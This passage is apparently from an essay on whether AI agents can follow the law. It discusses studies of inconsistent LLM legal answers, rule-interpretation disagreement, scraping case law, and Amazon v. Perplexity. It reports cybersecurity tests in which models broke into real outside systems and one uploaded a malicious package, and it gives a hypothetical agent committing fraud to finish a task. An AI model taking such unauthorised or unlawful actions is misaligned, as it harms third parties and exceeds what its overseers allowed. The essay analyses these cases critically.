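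## Tests of AI systems and early cases about AI agents

An agent must notice that a legal question is open before it can decide to ask a lawyer or avoid the act. Experiments so far suggest that one easy check, asking a language model the same question several times to see whether the answer changes, is unreliable. The first court rulings about agents show which parts of their conduct lawyers argue about.

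### Asking a hard question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, started with 500 US federal appeals decided by a two-to-one vote. They excluded the shortest opinions, which tend to depend on simple procedural points, the longest opinions, and all lawsuits based on state law. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names and was instructed not to hint at who had won. Three other models then answered each question 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

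| Model | Share of questions on which it was unstable | How often its answers matched the court's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The o1 model itself was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it answered, although its randomness can't be turned off.

All of these models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, and the questions had divided judges, so the figures don't show how often a current agent would give inconsistent answers to a routine question. Even for the models tested, the figures are minimums, because a model that gives its less common answer 5% of the time will still answer the same way 20 times in a row 36% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave nearly all the same answer on a disproportionate number of questions, so more repetitions would probably have revealed more instability.

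Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect that the changes come from tiny numerical differences, which arise when computers add the same numbers in a different order or on different hardware. Differences that small should change the result only when the two answers are almost equally likely. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, and said the answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

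Most of the instability was specific to each model, though something about the questions mattered a little. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, but the correlations between the models' stability were only 0.12 to 0.18. Open law is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since it should have made all three models unstable on the same questions.

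Consistent answers are also a poor sign that the law is clear. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, although federal judges had disagreed on every question. An agent that took consistency to mean the law was clear would have gone ahead without hesitation on about nine-tenths of them.

Checking one model's answer against another's helps less than it seems to, because two models can agree on a question that experienced judges disagreed about. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o agreed with each other 79% of the time, far more often than either agreed with the courts. The condensed versions may have made one side look stronger, or similar training may have given the models similar tendencies.

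### Questions with agreed answers

LegalBench, a widely used collection of short legal tasks, is almost the opposite of a sample of litigated cases. A typical task is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. Researchers score the models against an answer key, so the task writers needed questions that had answers.

In the workshop proceedings on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5. The law behind the questions didn't become clearer between the two models, so GPT-3.5's extra mistakes were failures of the model. Some of the gain could come from test questions leaking into training data, a risk the proceedings mention. Grades on law school exams also rose, from no better than a B for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to several A+ grades for o3.

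This is why a model's errors and inconsistent answers can't be used to measure indeterminacy. A weak model will give inconsistent answers to easy questions that a strong one may answer consistently, even though the share of open questions is the same for both. On the split appeals, by contrast, even an ideal lawyer couldn't expect to match the courts every time, because a panel with one different member might have ruled the other way.

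Averaging the two samples would not show how often an agent will meet an open question, because one contains only questions that divided judges and the other contains questions that could be marked right or wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues say that users of a benchmark should check whether its questions are representative of the real world, and neither sample was drawn from agents' work.

A model can also know the law and still break it. For example, it can correctly answer that impersonating a plumber to get a discount is fraud, and then do it when the discount is the quickest way to finish a task. A test of compliance would have to give agents tasks in which breaking the law gives them an advantage, and score their actions.

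### Rules that models read differently

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied the wording of rules instead of case outcomes. The researchers took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and asked five other models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

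Statutes are rarely that vague, and they usually specify whose conduct they cover. The researchers also chose the conversations at random, so many of the rules were probably irrelevant to the conversations. It's hard to judge, for example, whether a reply to a request for a bread recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit, and a lawyer would first want to know whether the rule was meant for recipes. As He and colleagues point out, the training methods that use such rules don't check whether a rule applies. The high rates of disagreement are therefore weak evidence about law, where the scope of a rule is often its clearest part.

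The second half of the study is more useful to a designer. He and his colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on ways lawyers read statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following the rule's purpose. They tried these on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Models given no instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule.

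They also had a model rewrite five vague rules so that all 12 ways of reading them would lead to the same answer. For "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average entropy of the answers fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The average would be 0.413 if one reading gave a different answer from the other 11 in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in about 8% of conversations.

Some of this clarity came from changing the rule from a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture to a duty not to "promote or condone" it. The bread recipe plainly satisfies the new version but does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning, though a lawyer might, since only the original requires action.

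A legislature can amend a statute in this way, but an agent has to obey the statute as it stands. Telling every agent to read statutes narrowly would make their answers more uniform without making the law more determinate, because a court might still decide a case based on the statute's purpose.

### Programs that visit websites

Courts dealt with one kind of automated conduct long before language models existed. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered an auction-comparison company to stop sending its program to eBay's site, which it was doing about 100,000 times a day although eBay had told it to stay out. The judge relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with another person's movable property. The parties settled before an appeals court ruled. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, a dispute over mass emails, California's highest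 court held by four votes to three that the tort requires some harm to the computer system, which weakened the earlier ruling.

Website owners also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking statute from 1984. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Stealing a password to read someone's files is a clear violation. It is much less clear whether the statute covers a program that, after the website's owner has objected, opens pages anyone can see or enters an account with the account holder's permission.

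In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page and caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their login details with that company. Anyone who continues after receiving a letter telling them to stop is acting without authorization.

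The leading dispute over public pages began in 2017, when LinkedIn told the company hiQ to stop collecting information from LinkedIn members' public profiles. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use. The majority held that he hadn't broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system and his reasons for doing so didn't matter. It left open whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can.

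In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ at a preliminary stage, reasoning that hacking law's concept of unauthorized access probably doesn't apply to pages open to everyone. A few months later the trial judge found that hiQ's scraping had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The two companies then settled, and hiQ had to stop scraping.

After the eBay order, courts took 22 years to reach a fairly firm answer about one statute and one type of page in one part of the country. During that time, nobody doubted that a person could read a public page in a browser or that guessing passwords to copy card numbers was a crime. The doubt was about automated programs whose owners had ignored a request to stay off the site.

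### Amazon v. Perplexity

AI agents again raised the question of whether software may use a customer's account when the website objects. Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it wouldn't allow this. Browsers send websites a short label that identifies them, but Perplexity chose not to use one that would show when the assistant was active, so Amazon couldn't easily block it. In a letter sent before it sued, Amazon (2025) complained that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method.

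Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping bots in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that the trial judge temporarily blocked the bots in March 2026. The judge had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. On August 4, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit unanimously set the order aside. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, this was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can lawfully enter online platforms.

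Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depends on how Perplexity's assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's screen and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the browser on the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and Smith treated the assistant as a tool. Following *Van Buren*, he took "access" to mean entering the system, and concluded that the customer had used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers.

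Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers decide what the assistant does next, which is very different from a browser filling in an address. Amazon also relied on *Power Ventures*. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that the company itself had accessed Facebook.

He found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. On Amazon's reading, he noted, customers might face prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Lenity supplies an answer when other legal materials leave two possible readings, so anyone who counts it among the accepted methods of legal reasoning will find less indeterminacy in criminal law. But judges often disagree about whether a statute is ambiguous enough for lenity to apply, so an agent can't assume that courts will read every doubtful prohibition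 in the defendant's favor.

If reasonable judges don't disagree in easy cases, as Fischman assumes, then either this case was hard or the trial judge made a clear error. McCarthy (2026) takes the second view in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and had earlier called the trial court's decision "a shockingly poor effort".

Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, is less sure that the appeals court settled much. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which, as he understands the facts, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them run it. Under Smith's reasoning, Ticketmaster might have had to sue the brokers instead. Goldman expects courts to hold a software company responsible once it does enough for its users, but says no one can currently tell how much is enough. This uncertainty and Smith's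 remark that earlier cases offered no perfect analogue suggest that the appeal was hard to decide.

An agent that predicted court rulings would have classified its visits to Amazon as probably illegal in April 2026 and probably legal under the same statute in August, although Congress hadn't amended it.

MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, and that the court left it in place on September 10. Smith had noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, and Amazon is now trying to do so. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove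 Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violates the conditions they had agreed to.

At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had cut some of the amended complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

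After 13 months, the appeals court has answered the question for one federal statute and its California counterpart, on the facts before it. The answer depends on which computers exchange data, so a court could reach a different one for an assistant built differently, even if the purchase looked the same to the customer. Nobody in the case disputed that customers may log in and shop for themselves.

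### Break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

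A person who knowingly did the same to a real company would plainly be breaking the law, since Congress passed the CFAA to stop this conduct. O'Keefe's fictive approach asks whether an act would be illegal for a human, so under it the legal question is easy. The models' errors were about the facts, and clearer law wouldn't have prevented them.

It is harder to say whether anyone committed an offense. The CFAA requires intentional access, and a human tester who had been told the targets were simulated could argue that they never intended to enter a real system without permission. If a court followed Smith and treated the model as a tool, it would have to decide whether the people who ran the tests intended the access, and those people had made a mistake in setting up the tests. It's possible that nobody violated the CFAA. The companies whose systems the models entered might still sue for negligence,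 but they would have to show who had been careless.

Designers can build a law-following agent without first settling these questions about blame. The agent needs to apply the rule against breaking into computers and give serious weight to evidence that a computer is real.

### What the early disputes leave open

A case about new technology can be easy, even when a party tries to make it hard. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

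A December 2026 ruling on automated data collection was similar in this respect. Reddit had sued Oxylabs, accusing it of scraping data for Perplexity. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that the judge largely refused to dismiss the suit. The judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs just because it also offers its service for legitimate purposes or is based in Lithuania. The court has not yet decided whether the scraping was unlawful.

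| Conduct | Settled | Open |
|---|---|---|
| A program collects public web pages after the owner objects | A person may read the pages in a browser | When the site's terms bind the program's owner |
| A shopping agent enters a customer's account after the store objects | The customer may log in and shop | When the agent's maker is responsible, and what the store can claim under its terms |
| A model breaks into a company's systems during a test | A person may not knowingly do this | Whether anyone had the required intent, and who must pay for the damage |
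| A chatbot misinforms an airline's customer | The airline can't blame the chatbot as a separate entity, at least in British Columbia | How far this extends to agents that make deals |

As with the dishwasher pump, the open questions are mostly about who is legally responsible for an act, except where a website's operator has prohibited AI agents.

### Which agent disputes become public

These disputes are not a fair sample of what agents do, just as published appeals are not a fair sample of law in general. A website can object only to an agent it detects. Amazon says in its complaint, quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, that agents must identify themselves so that it can protect its customers. An agent that passes for an ordinary browser and causes no trouble may never be noticed, and one that leaves when asked won't end up in court.

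The parties were also unusual. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools, and a ruling about Comet could affect every agent that visits its store, so Amazon had far more at stake than a few orders. Civil liberties groups, newspapers, retailers and airlines all filed briefs in the appeal.

The security incidents, by contrast, came to light because the companies that ran the tests looked for them and disclosed them. But the testers had asked the models to attack computer systems, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often an agent that books trains or answers letters would break into a computer system.

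Both kinds of selection probably make agents' conduct look more legally doubtful or more dangerous than it usually is. They also hide some problems. An agent may mislead thousands of people slightly, or ignore a consumer's right to a refund, without anyone noticing.

Developers could get a better sample from their own logs, which record what agents do, including the many tasks that end without a complaint. Courts have never had such a record of what people do. A developer could draw tasks from the logs at random, have several lawyers judge separately whether each step was lawful, and count how often the lawyers disagree. The logs contain users' private business, so outside researchers would need the users' consent or a reliable way to remove personal details.
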